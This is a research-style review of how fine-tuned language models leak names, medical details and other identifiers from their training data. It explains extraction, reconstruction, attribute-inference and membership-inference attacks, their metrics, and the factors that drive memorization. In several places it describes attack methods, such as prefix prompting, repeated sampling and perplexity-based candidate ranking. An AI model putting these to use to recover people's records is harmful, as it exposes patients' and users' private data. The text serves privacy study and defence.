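# Leakage of personal identifiers, medical records and location from fine-tuned language models

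## What fine-tuning is, which personal data it uses, and how leakage is measured

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, usually specialised dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its patient notes so that it drafts discharge summaries in the house style, and a company might do the same with customer chats or emails. The fine-tuned model can later reproduce names, addresses or diagnoses from those records, or produce text from which someone can work them out. Privacy researchers call this leakage. It is hard to measure because a model can also guess a person's email address or home town correctly without having trained on it.

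### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. After "the patient lives in", a model might give "a" a probability of 0.2 and "Toledo" 0.0003. To write text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Multiplying the steps gives the probability of a whole passage:

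Pr(w₁, …, wₙ) = Pr(w₁) × Pr(w₂ | w₁) × … × Pr(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers. Each training step adjusts the weights to make the token that came next in the training text slightly more probable. If that token was part of someone's phone number, the phone number becomes more probable too. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) point out in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* that a model could meet this objective perfectly by memorizing every record, which is neither feasible nor what its developers want.

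Continued pretraining applies this procedure to raw text, with every token as a target. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model this way, making three passes over 378,035 clinical notes that still contained the patients' names.

Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of an input and the desired response. Training minimises

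L(θ) = −log f_θ(r | c, i)

where θ stands for the weights, i for the instruction, r for the response and c for any context, such as earlier turns of a conversation. Only the response counts towards the loss. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, draw the consequence for privacy. Suppose a user types in a birth date and asks for help with an email to a doctor. If the assistant's draft repeats the date, training directly raises the probability of that date. If the date appears only in the user's question, it affects the weights indirectly.

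Developers can use both methods in turn. In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026), continued pretraining on health records fitted the model to their content and order, and took 85 hours of GPU time. Fine-tuning the resulting model to predict deaths in intensive care took another 26 hours.

Either method can update all the weights or use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, LoRA learns a matrix B of size d × r and a matrix A of size r × k, and the model then runs with

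W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where α is a constant and r is small. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 8, the full matrix has about 16.8 million entries and the two small ones together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) used r = 8 on a 13-billion-parameter model and trained under 1% of its weights. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), reported a 10,000-fold cut in trainable parameters for GPT-3. LoRA saves memory and money, but it does nothing to the training data: the same names and diagnoses pass through the model.

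### Who trains on private records, and what the records contain

The notes that Ronaghi and colleagues used came from 192 small family-medicine practices across 44 US states and covered 26,948 patients, half of them for 3.8 years or longer. Clinicians copy passages from one visit's notes into the next, and *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) lists autofilled text, templated language and repeated documentation among the common defects of such data. One patient's diagnosis may therefore occur a dozen times in the training set, next to stock phrases that appear in thousands of patients' notes.

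Chat records are the other large source. According to Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all trained by default on chats from at least some of their consumer services, unless the user opted out, while business customers had stronger protection. Companies do not publish these chats, so Furukawa and Oprea built a substitute. They took real medical and legal questions from Reddit and had a language model add follow-up turns with invented personal details, so that one record holds both the user's identity and their medical or legal problem, as in a real conversation. In these turns the user asks for clinics near home, wants help editing an email to a doctor that includes a name, birth date and phone number, asks about an insurance policy by its number, or needs a court filing that includes a Social Security number.

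### Identifiers and protected health information

Personally identifiable information (PII) consists of direct and indirect identifiers. A direct identifier, such as a phone number or passport number, identifies a person by itself, while an indirect identifier does so only in combination with others. For example, many people share any given gender, birth date or postcode, but Lukas and colleagues cite an estimate that the three together identify between 63% and 87% of the US population.

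US law also has a category for medical data called protected health information (PHI), which is identifiable information about a person's health, care or payment for care. HHS, the US health department, gives the example of a phone book, whose names and numbers are not PHI. A name becomes PHI when it appears on a list of a clinic's patients. A report that the average age of a health plan's members is 45 is not PHI because it doesn't identify anyone. The privacy rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, applies to health care providers that bill electronically, health plans, clearinghouses and the businesses that handle data for them. A chatbot company outside these groups can hold the same diagnosis as a clinic without being subject to HIPAA.

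An organisation that removes the identifiers may use the records freely, including for training. The regulation, eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, offers two routes. A qualified expert can determine and document that the risk of identification is very small. Or the organisation can follow the method that HHS calls Safe Harbor and remove 18 types of identifier, for the patient and also for relatives, employers and household members:

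1. names
2. places smaller than a state, including street, city, county and postcode (the first three digits of a postcode may stay if they cover more than 20,000 people)
3. dates tied to the person, except the year, and all ages over 89
4. telephone numbers
5. fax numbers
6. email addresses
7. Social Security numbers
8. medical record numbers
9. health plan numbers
10. account numbers
11. certificate and licence numbers
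12. vehicle identifiers, including number plates
13. device identifiers and serial numbers
14. web addresses
15. IP addresses
16. biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voice prints
17. full-face photographs and similar images
18. any other unique number, characteristic or code

The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. A looser format, the limited data set, removes 16 direct identifiers but may keep dates, town and postcode. It still counts as PHI, and the recipient must sign an agreement on its use.

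Safe Harbor removes listed identifiers from a medical record but leaves the clinical narrative in place. HHS describes the remaining risk of identification as very small but not zero. Ronaghi and colleagues are more concerned about free text, because a patient's occupation, family relationships and long medical history can still point to them after the listed identifiers are removed. A note can also reveal the area where a patient lives.

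### Leakage from the weights and leakage at run time

A model can also reveal personal details from its input that it never trained on. Chim, Pearson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation*, had six models write clinical notes from 420 transcripts of consultations. They had inserted a private fact about a third person, such as a colleague's political views, into each transcript. With no instructions about privacy or format, the models included such material in between 7% and 36% of the notes. The facts came from the transcripts, not the models' weights. A chatbot that looks up a customer's file and shows it to the wrong customer also leaks data from its input.

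The remedies differ because access controls can keep a file away from a model at run time, whereas a detail in the weights is in every copy of the model. Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers have neglected the run-time problem. Of the 1,322 privacy papers they counted, 92% dealt with memorization of training data or cryptographic protection of chats. Their criticism of research priorities is fair, but an organisation about to train on patient notes still has to know what the weights will contain, so from here on we cover leakage from the weights.

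### Four kinds of leakage

A clinic might fine-tune a model on notes like this invented one: "Elena Marsh, born 14 March 1971, seen at Hollis Road Clinic, Toledo, on 3 June 2024. Phone 419-555-0142. Continues bictegravir daily." Bictegravir is a drug for HIV.

*Untargeted extraction* recovers any personal details, whoever they belong to. An attacker who has never heard of Elena Marsh could let the model generate thousands of passages, collect everything that looks like a phone number, and find hers, 419-555-0142, among the results. Lukas and colleagues ran this attack on their models with 15,000 queries, each generating 256 tokens from an empty prompt.

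*Targeted reconstruction* recovers a missing detail about one named or described person. For example, an attacker who knows a patient's name gives the model a prefix (text to continue), such as "The date of birth of Elena Marsh is", and compares candidate dates by the probability the model assigns to each. The attack succeeds only if it recovers her birth date, not another patient's. Lukas and colleagues define a separate attack, "inference", for the easier case in which the attacker already has a short list containing the answer.

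In *attribute inference*, an attacker deduces a property that nobody stated. The note never mentions HIV. But if the attacker prompts the model with Elena Marsh's name and appointment, and it generates a new note that refers to her HIV clinic visits or her viral load, the attacker learns the diagnosis even though the model reproduces no sentence of the original.

*Membership inference* tests whether a given record was in the training data. The attacker already has the note, or a close copy, and checks whether it is unusually easy for the model to predict. For this clinic, the answer reveals little. If the clinic had trained the model only on notes from its HIV patients, a positive result would indicate that the patient has HIV.

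### The measures

The extraction rate, or recall, is the share of the personal details in the training data that an attack recovers. If the clinic's notes contain 200 phone numbers and the attacker gathers 50 candidates, 20 of which appear in the notes, the extraction rate is 20 out of 200, or 10%. Precision is the share of candidates that are correct, here 20 out of 50, or 40%. The higher the precision, the more the attacker can trust any one candidate. For targeted attacks, Furukawa and Oprea report Recall@N, the share of attempts in which the right answer is among the attacker's top N guesses. A Recall@50 of 15% is much weaker evidence of danger than a Recall@1 of 15%.

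Two rates measure how well a membership inference attack works. Say an attacker tests 200 notes from the training set and 1,000 from outside it, and flags 60 of the first group and 10 of the second as training notes. The true positive rate is 60 out of 200, or 30%, and the false positive rate is 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. Random guessing yields equal rates, so an attack with a true positive rate of 1% at a false positive rate of 1% does no better than guessing.

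AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and three negatives score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

An attack can have a high AUROC and still pick out few people with confidence. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, attacked GPT-2, a small older model, after fine-tuning it on encyclopedia text. The attack had an AUROC of 0.98, but it detected 66.3% of the training passages at a false positive rate of 1% and only 14.0% at 0.1%. Results at low false positive rates also show differences between training methods. On news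 articles, at the 1% rate, the attack detected 82.6% of training passages after full fine-tuning and 1.5% after LoRA, which is barely above guessing. LoRA helped less on Llama 2, a larger model with seven billion parameters, where it lowered detection from 99.0% to 17.6%, a sixfold reduction compared with 55-fold on GPT-2.

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive calls that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is. If an attack flags half of the patients with HIV and 2% of those without it, its PPV is about 95% in a test group where 45.5% of patients have HIV. In a group of 10,000 patients where 0.99% have HIV, the same attack flags about 50 of the 99 patients with HIV and 198 without it, so its PPV is only 20%. The 45.5% prevalence comes from Ronaghi and colleagues' test group, and the 0.99% from their training set. They report a PPV of 1.00 for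 HIV when the attacker knew a patient's name, birth date and last appointment. That result applies to the test group and covers only the generated notes that mentioned HIV, so it should not be applied to a clinic's whole patient list.

### Why every rate needs a comparison

Suppose the clinic's model completes "Elena Marsh, phone 419-555-0142, lives in" with "Toledo" in 30 of 100 attempts. The same model before fine-tuning does so in 28 of 100, because 419 is the area code for Toledo. At most two of the 30 percentage points can therefore be leakage from the clinic's notes.

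Published leakage figures have counted identifiers that the model could infer from the prompt. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a multilingual model the text that came before real email addresses in its training data. It completed 527 of them correctly, a rate of 1.08%. In those cases, the prompt contained a stretch of text matching 90% of the address on average, compared with 50% for the failures. Many of the recovered phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by a digit or two. When the team used only prompts with little overlap, recovery fell to near zero in all 32 languages. These were pretrained models. Fine-tuned models retain more of their smaller datasets, so the near-zero result does not carry over to them, but the same flaw applies when testing them.

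The simplest correction is to run the same attack on the base model, which has not been fine-tuned. Furukawa and Oprea subtracted that score from the fine-tuned model's. They also left New York and Los Angeles out of their city tests, because the base model answered almost every prompt with one of the two. Lukas and colleagues went further and discarded every detail that the base model could already produce. They acknowledge that this misses real leaks about people who share a celebrity's name.

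Subtracting the base model's score doesn't separate what a model learned from a patient's own records from the general patterns it learned in fine-tuning. For example, fine-tuning on a Toledo clinic's notes teaches a model that patients tend to live in Toledo, which raises its score for everyone in the city, including people who have never been to the clinic. Ronaghi and colleagues controlled for this by testing one model on two groups of patients, one from the training data and one from outside it, matched on age, sex and number of notes. When the prompt held only facts such as age, occupation and marital status, the AUROC for sensitive diagnoses was the same in both groups. With the name, birth date and details of the last appointment, the AUROC was 0.223 higher for the patients in the training data, and their records account for that difference.

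*Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) describes the strictest test, called LiRA. It involves training one set of models with a given record and another without it, then checking which set the target model more closely resembles. Differential privacy, a defence that limits how much one record can change a trained model, is based on the same comparison. LiRA can require hundreds of extra models, as Ilić and colleagues note, so most studies of fine-tuned models use the earlier checkpoint or a matched group for comparison instead.

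## How personal details are stored during fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model stores personal details in its weights, not in a readable list of patients. A detail is stored when training has changed the weights so that the model gives it a higher probability after certain text than it would have without the record. The size of the increase depends mainly on how long training runs, how large its steps are, how many other records there are, and whether the detail follows from anything else in the text.

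### From the training loss to one name

For a text of n tokens, training minimises the negative log-likelihood:

L(θ) = −[log f_θ(x₁) + log f_θ(x₂ | x₁) + … + log f_θ(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Each term uses the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to the actual next token, so tokens given a low probability add a lot to the loss.

The invented clinic note from earlier contains the patient's name, "Elena Marsh", and the phrase "seen at Hollis Road Clinic". If, before fine-tuning, the model gives "Marsh" a probability of 0.0002 after "Elena" and "at" a probability of 0.9 after "seen", then "Marsh" adds 8.5 to the loss and "at" adds 0.1, using natural logarithms.

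The model computes its probabilities from a score for every token in the vocabulary. The slope of the loss with respect to a score is p − 1 for the token that came next and p for every other token, where p is that token's current probability. A training step moves against the slope, so it pushes the score of "Marsh" up with a strength of 0.9998, close to the maximum of 1, and the score of "at" with a strength of only 0.1. The name gets the strongest push in the sentence because it was the hardest token to predict. The same step pushes down the scores of other surnames, especially those the model considered most likely.

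The training step changes the scores by changing the weights, which the model also uses for all other text, so "Marsh" also becomes slightly more probable after other mentions of an Elena. Training on a note about Elena Ruiz then lowers that probability again. Thousands of notes contain "seen at", and each one makes the phrase more probable, so the model learns it early. Only one patient's notes make "Marsh" more probable, so the increase builds up only if training returns to them. The probability might be 0.01 after two passes over the data and 0.4 after ten.

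Whether the name appears in the output depends on how the program picks tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so if "Marsh" has a probability of 0.4, it appears every time when no other token has a higher probability, but never when "Ruiz" has 0.45. Random sampling produces "Marsh" in 40% of attempts. For longer details, the probabilities of the individual tokens multiply, so a phone number of four tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, appears in about 6% of samples. An attacker who draws 32 samples has an 87% chance of seeing it at least once.

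### Exposure

A probability is hard to interpret by itself, since 0.001 is high for a phone number and low for a common surname. Exposure, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares the true value with others of the same kind. The tester puts each candidate into the same text, ranks them by the probability the model assigns, and computes

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true one)

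Suppose the candidates are 64 birth dates, including Elena Marsh's. If the model ranks hers 16th before fine-tuning, the exposure is 6 − 4 = 2 bits. If it ranks hers second afterwards, the exposure is 6 − 1 = 5 bits. Ranking it first would give the maximum of 6 bits. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. A model that ranked the 64 dates at random would average about 1.4 bits, so a small positive exposure is not evidence of memorization.

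The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates, so exposures from different studies are often not comparable. With all 10,000 four-digit numbers as candidates, the maximum is 13.3 bits. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the true value and up to 63 others of the same type from the same collection as candidates, which caps exposure at 6 bits.

A detail can still have high exposure because the model guessed it well. To isolate the effect of the record, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also split each dataset in half, trained one model on each half with the same recipe, and took the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for a detail that only one half contained. If the model trained with Elena Marsh's note gives her surname a probability of 0.4 and the other gives it 0.0004, the difference is ln(1,000), or 6.9. Anything the models learn from both halves,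 such as the format of a phone number, cancels out. The average difference over many random splits equals the effect of including the record. A single pair of models gives a noisy estimate of that effect but takes far less compute than LiRA.

### Details that appear only in the input

In supervised fine-tuning, where only the response counts towards the loss, a name in the input can still affect the weights. The model computes the response from the whole input, and the training step adjusts the weights that processed the name along with the rest. Szep, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how much a model retains this way. They used three datasets:

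- about 30,000 synthetic financial texts in seven languages, which the model learned to sort into 52 types
- 2,553 German pathology reports on bone and soft-tissue tumours, from which it learned to extract five fields
- 26,306 German discharge summaries from a hospital's orthopaedics department, from which it learned to write the follow-up plan, with all personal details in the plans masked

Szep and colleagues fine-tuned with a memory-saving form of LoRA and stopped when performance on held-out texts no longer improved. They then ran a true-prefix test, in which they gave the model the 50 tokens that came before a name in the training text and let it continue for up to 25 tokens. An easier version added the first letter of the name. They counted how often the continuation contained the right name and, separately, how often it contained any name from the dataset.

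The table shows the counts for the discharge summaries before and after fine-tuning, under greedy decoding. The models are open ones from Meta (Llama), Google (Gemma) and Alibaba (Qwen), and each model's number is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Right name | Any name in the dataset | Right name, first letter given | Any name, first letter given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 1 → 1 | 1,940 → 1,604 | 25 → 91 | 9,638 → 11,754 |
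| Llama 3B | 6 → 6 | 945 → 4,803 | 40 → 57 | 9,112 → 13,920 |
| Llama 8B | 13 → 8 | 1,781 → 5,469 | 83 → 48 | 8,379 → 7,564 |
| Gemma 1B | 4 → 3 | 1,406 → 1,539 | 16 → 21 | 4,885 → 7,143 |
| Gemma 4B | 12 → 19 | 1,234 → 499 | 38 → 24 | 2,338 → 5,925 |
| Gemma 12B | 51 → 40 | 1,183 → 1,437 | 90 → 70 | 8,934 → 6,292 |
| Qwen 1.7B | 3 → 7 | 3,272 → 9,185 | 15 → 47 | 10,633 → 11,650 |

Exact recovery was rare, and fine-tuning barely changed it. Without the first letter, the seven models together produced the correct name 90 times before fine-tuning and 84 times after. Drawing 32 random samples for each prefix produced many more correct names, but the number fell after fine-tuning, from 82 to 71 for Llama 1B, from 164 to 133 for 3B and from 478 to 226 for 8B.

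Matches to any name rose in five of the seven models, with or without the first letter. With the first letter, the two exceptions were the largest models, Llama 8B and Gemma 12B. These matches are weak evidence of leakage about a patient, because a model that has learned to write German hospital letters will produce more German names, some of which will appear in the 26,306 letters. The hospital letters also name doctors, and the counts do not separate them from patients.

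Chance accounts for some of the changes too. Szep and colleagues repeated the Llama 1B training with five random seeds. The any-name count ranged from 376 to 2,925, compared with 1,940 for the base model. With the first letter, it averaged 9,835, compared with 9,638 for the base model, so the rise to 11,754 in the table almost disappears. The right-name count with the first letter exceeded the base model's 25 in all five runs. But the fine-tuned models recovered between 12 and 15 different names and the base model recovered 15, so the extra hits were repeats. The fivefold rise in the any-name count for Llama 3B may be real, but it comes from one run, and that count varied almost eightfold between runs of the 1B model.

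Other prompts produced far more matches. When Szep and colleagues told the fine-tuned Llama 1B that it was carrying out a data recovery task, any-name matches rose to 46,186. They conclude that the plain prefix test gives a lower bound on memorization. But the base model produced 45,637 matches with the same prompt, so fine-tuning accounts for at most about 1% of the fine-tuned model's matches.

Fine-tuning reduced Llama 1B's correct guesses across all types of personal detail in the discharge summaries from 2,148 to 1,378, out of about 231,000 details tested. Most of the drop was in correct guesses of postcodes, which fell from 775 to 30. The 775 covered only 19 different postcodes, which suggests that the base model was repeating a few likely ones. The masked training targets also contributed to the decline, because the fine-tuned model more often wrote a mask where a detail belonged.

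On the pathology reports, greedy decoding produced no correct names before or after fine-tuning, while 32 random samples per prefix produced 72 correct names before and 63 after. On the financial texts, the rate of exact recovery rose from 10.0% to 11.3%. The high rate before fine-tuning is unsurprising because the texts contain placeholder values such as "John Doe". English and Spanish details were recovered three to four percentage points more often than German, Italian or Swedish ones, but the texts are synthetic, so this may not hold for real records.

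Fine-tuning still clearly raised the probability that Llama 1B assigned to the names in the discharge summaries. Some of that increase must come from learning what such summaries look like, because the comparison was with the base model, not a model trained on other summaries. For details that occur only in inputs, the evidence so far shows higher probabilities but very few names that an attacker could tie to the right record.

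### Training length, learning rate and amount of data

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied what drives memorization in fine-tuning by training Pythia research models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and changing one condition at a time. They used three datasets. The first contained student essays with realistic substitute names and contact details, and they trained the model to predict every token. The second contained synthetic job applications, from which the model learned to copy out the applicant's email address, phone number and street address. The third contained published medical cases, each with an invented patient identifier attached, and the model learned to give the diagnosis. For the applications and medical cases, they tested the model without the document, so it could answer only from memory.

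The tests measure how well a score separates details in the training data from unseen ones, using the AUROC rescaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The models are small by current standards. Some tests use only 20 training records, few enough that chance alone can produce a value of 0.26.

Longer training was the clearest cause of memorization. Developers commonly stop training when the loss on held-out texts stops falling. When training continued, memorization kept rising until the model had trained for about ten times as long, then levelled off. In 35 matched pairs of runs on the job applications, the model at the usual stopping point assigned secret codes from its training data 2.6 times the probability of unseen ones. After extended training, the ratio was 112. Average exposure rose from 2.4 to 3.6 bits, and the share of codes that ranked first among the candidates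 rose from 8% to 27%.

Stopping training early helped less on the essays, where memorization rose from the start. Names and phone numbers are a tiny share of an essay's tokens, so the loss on held-out essays mostly reflects ordinary prose and can keep falling while the model memorizes phone numbers.

A higher learning rate, which means larger training steps, also increased memorization. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found this even among models that fitted the training data equally well, so faster progress from larger steps does not fully explain it. On the medical cases, the rescaled AUROC based on the model's raw probabilities differed by 0.3 to 0.4 between the highest and lowest rates, even after training loss had fallen almost to zero for all the models. The gap was about 0.1 or less when measured against a comparison model trained at the same rate, so much of the difference was a general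 rise in confidence. The researchers have not tested an explanation for the rest.

Models memorized less when fine-tuned on more data. With extended training on the job applications, the ratio between trained and unseen codes fell from about 5,500 with 20 applicants to 2.7 with 2,198. Each record seems to have more effect when there are fewer others. On the essays and applications, the difference was not explained by the model making more passes over small datasets before stopping. A clinic with a few hundred patients therefore faces a greater risk than a hospital network using the same fine-tuning method.

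### Details that follow from nothing else

A model can infer "Toledo" from the area code 419, but it cannot infer the last four digits of the phone number. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested this difference with applicant numbers that a hidden rule computed from six facts in each application. They made five versions of the rule, from a small lookup table to a complicated calculation, and kept the rest of the text identical. The models learned the lookup table, which let them derive the number for new applicants, and they memorized almost nothing by the usual stopping point. They never learned the other four rules, so they could lower the loss only by tying each number to the applicant's name and application ID. With continued training under one of these harder rules, the two larger models reproduced the exact number for 15% to 20% of the training applicants without seeing the application.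 Comparison models trained on other applicants reproduced none of these numbers.

A model can memorize rare records more strongly when they are part of a large dataset than when it trains on them alone. In another test, 20 of 2,000 examples asked for an applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit figure that appeared nowhere in the application. When the model trained on only those 20, it reached its stopping point after one pass because there was nothing general to learn. When it trained on all 2,000, it made about ten passes because the other examples kept the held-out loss falling. Relative to a comparison model, training on the full set raised the probability of the secret numbers 66 times as much as training on the 20 alone for the 70-million-parameter model, and 15 times as much for the 160-million-parameter model.

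An organisation could fail to notice that its model is memorizing details of a few unusual patients, because the overall loss can still look normal. This effect may be weaker in large models. It did not appear in models with one billion or eight billion parameters trained on related mixtures of medical cases and other records, because they learned the common examples within one or two passes and training then stopped.

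The effect of the type of task is less clear. Earlier work found more memorization when models learned to summarise or chat than when they learned to classify. Szep and colleagues recovered the most names from a classification dataset, the synthetic financial texts, but the base model already recovered nearly as many, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of the task.

### Which weights training changes

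Models generally memorize less when fine-tuning trains fewer weights. *PrivAuditor* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of adapting a seven-billion-parameter Llama model to corporate climate-policy texts. A membership inference attack using a reference model detected training records with an AUROC of 0.63 after prompt-tuning (which trains only a short set of numbers placed before the input), 0.74 after LoRA and 0.88 after full fine-tuning. Task accuracy was nearly the same for all three, between 66% and 68%, up from 49% before adaptation.

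Leakage depends on which weights are trained as well as how many. Language models use attention to draw on earlier tokens. The query and key matrices determine how much weight each earlier token gets, the value matrix determines what information passes on, and the output matrix combines the results. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, applied LoRA to one type of matrix at a time in a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and trained it on about 3,000 short reports of drug side effects. At rank 1, the smallest setting, membership inference had an AUROC of 0.80 for the value matrices and 0.77 for the output matrices, but 0.68 for the query or key matrices. Leaving the value and output matrices untrained could reduce task performance, since they were among the most useful to train in the original LoRA experiments.

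Savine also found that the fine-tuned model best reproduced the sentences to which it gave the highest probability. Probability under the base model had no such relation to memorization, so nobody could have used the base model to identify the records most at risk, at least among these rather uniform reports.

Results on LoRA rank, the number r that sets the size of the added matrices, look inconsistent. In Savine's tests, memorization rose with rank and levelled off at around 50. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found a rescaled AUROC of 0.17 at rank 1 and 0.51 at rank 64 for the 20 rare secret numbers. Szep and colleagues got 40 exact name matches at both rank 8 and rank 64, though the number of different names rose from 17 to 23. Savine and Ustaomeroglu's team measured probabilities, which can rise a lot before a name becomes the model's most likely output. Szep's team counted the names the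 model produced, many of which the base model could already produce.

### Why studies disagree about repetition and model size

Pretraining research had established that models memorize repeated text more. In the discharge summaries, however, Szep and colleagues found that the number of times a name occurred explained under 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in letter headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when the learning rate was ten times higher. They call repetition a poor predictor and suggest that the surrounding text and the name's usefulness for the task matter more. Still, the 24% figure corresponds to a moderate correlation of about 0.49.

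In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) added real medical records of 296 patients to medical question-and-answer data, with 30% of the records repeated ten times. When given the start of a passage, the fine-tuned model reproduced the next 50 tokens far more often for the repeated records than for the others.

Bossy and colleagues repeated whole records, while Szep and colleagues looked at repeated names. In the copied records, the same words preceded the same detail each time, so every copy pushed the weights in the same direction. A surname that occurs 50 times in discharge summaries may belong to several people and follow different text each time. The names in Szep and colleagues' study also appeared only in inputs, where they added nothing to the loss. The repeated records more closely match a clinic whose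 staff copy passages from one note to the next.

LoRA protects well against an attacker who has no part of a record, but less well against one who already holds some of it. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on scientific papers and repeated each one up to 20 times. At the highest repetition, over half of the passages generated after full fine-tuning paraphrased a training text. After LoRA, the rate of copying stayed near zero at every level of repetition. However, their prompts were essentially empty, so they measured only what the model reproduced unaided. Savine gave a model trained with rank-1 LoRA the first half of a sentence that had occurred 16 times in the training data, and the model completed it word for word when the sampling strongly favoured the most probable tokens. Bossy and colleagues also supplied the beginning of the text, and found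 that LoRA reduced memorization by up to a factor of ten compared with full fine-tuning but did not eliminate it.

The measured effect of model size on memorization depends heavily on the learning rate and when training stops. Zhu and colleagues and Bossy and colleagues both found more memorization in larger models, and Wang and Li found the same for full fine-tuning but not for LoRA. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that larger models memorized more when training ran too long, but found no consistent pattern at the usual stopping point. On the essays, the one-billion-parameter model memorized the most when all sizes used the same learning rate. When its rate was one-tenth of the others', it memorized less than the 70-million-parameter model. Bossy and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each model, so their comparison may mix the effect of size with that of the learning rate.

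Larger models are also better at guessing names before any fine-tuning. In the true-prefix test, the fine-tuned Gemma models with one, four and 12 billion parameters produced the right name 3, 19 and 40 times. The largest had produced the right name 51 times before it was trained on the discharge summaries, so the increase with model size doesn't show that larger models memorized more of them.

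## Names, email addresses and birth dates: recovering identifiers

Fine-tuned models seldom reproduce the right name when names appear only in their inputs, as Szep and colleagues found with hospital letters. Most evidence of recovery comes from models that learn to write the identifiers themselves. Lukas and colleagues measured recovery in 2023 for models trained on every word of court cases, emails and reviews. Furukawa and Oprea did so in 2026 for chat models whose training replies contained a user's email address or birth date.

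### Three games for an attacker

Lukas and colleagues define each attack as a game. A challenger trains a model on private records. The attacker can send the model any text and see the probability of every possible next token. What else the attacker gets depends on the game:

- In *extraction*, the attacker sees no records and knows only how many different personal details the training data contains. The attacker hands in at most that many guesses, and the score is the recall.
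- In *reconstruction*, the challenger picks a training record, masks the personal details and shows the attacker the text on both sides of one mask. The attacker gives a single answer, which must match exactly.
- In *inference*, the attacker gets the same masked record and a list of candidates that includes the right answer. With 100 candidates, a random pick is right 1% of the time.

The definition of extraction also subtracts the best score anyone could reach without access to the model. Nobody can compute that score exactly, so the team removed every detail that the base model already produced from the experiments.

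The team fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, on three datasets. The first held 118,161 statements of fact from cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The second was a sample of Enron staff emails, which a US regulator made public after investigating the energy company. The third held 78,794 Yelp reviews of dentists, psychologists and other health services. These reviews are public posts that mostly mention first names or a doctor's surname, so results from them are weak evidence about leakage from patient notes.

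### Using the text on both sides

An earlier reconstruction attack, called TAB after the key that accepts a suggested word, gives the model the text before the mask and takes the most likely continuation. It ignores everything after the mask. In the invented note "On 3 June [MASK] came to the clinic. Mrs Marsh still takes her tablets", the useful clue is the name in the second sentence, which TAB would not use.

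Lukas and colleagues use both sides. They fill any other masks with plausible words from a public model. Then they let the fine-tuned model continue the text before the mask until they have 64 candidate names, put each name into the gap and compute the perplexity of the whole passage:

PPL(w₁, …, wₙ) = exp(−(1/n) × [log Pr(w₁) + … + log Pr(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)])

A lower perplexity means that the model assigns the passage a higher probability, and the attack returns the name that gives the lowest perplexity. On the emails, this raised GPT-2 Medium's rate from 0.67% to 7.26%, which is the basis for the paper's claim of a tenfold gain. Emails suit the attack because names often appear near the top, with little text before them. The largest gain on the court cases was about threefold, and the smallest model's rate on the reviews rose only from 0.33% to 0.42%.

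The table shows results for GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. The numbers in brackets are for the same model trained with differential privacy at ε = 8, where a lower ε means stronger protection.

| Attack | Court cases | Emails | Health reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, recall | 23.0% (3.0%) | 7.2% (2.3%) | 13.6% (6.5%) |
| Extraction, precision | 29.6% (2.9%) | 35.4% (11.6%) | 14.3% (7.7%) |
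| Reconstruction of names | 18.3% (0.6%) | 12.7% (0.6%) | 1.7% (0.4%) |
| Inference from 100 candidates | 70.1% (8.3%) | 50.5% (3.8%) | 28.3% (4.3%) |

An attacker who knew nothing about the court cases could collect nearly a quarter of the names in them, although seven in ten of the names collected would be wrong. Stopping early makes the list more reliable, since precision fell from 50% after the model had generated 500,000 tokens to 30% after four million.

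A model asked for an email address nearly always writes something that looks like one, whether or not the address is real. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) therefore counts only values that researchers can find in the training data. In the paper's test, GPT-J-6B, a pretrained model, was given a blank email header 5,000 times and produced 374 different addresses from the Enron emails it had trained on.

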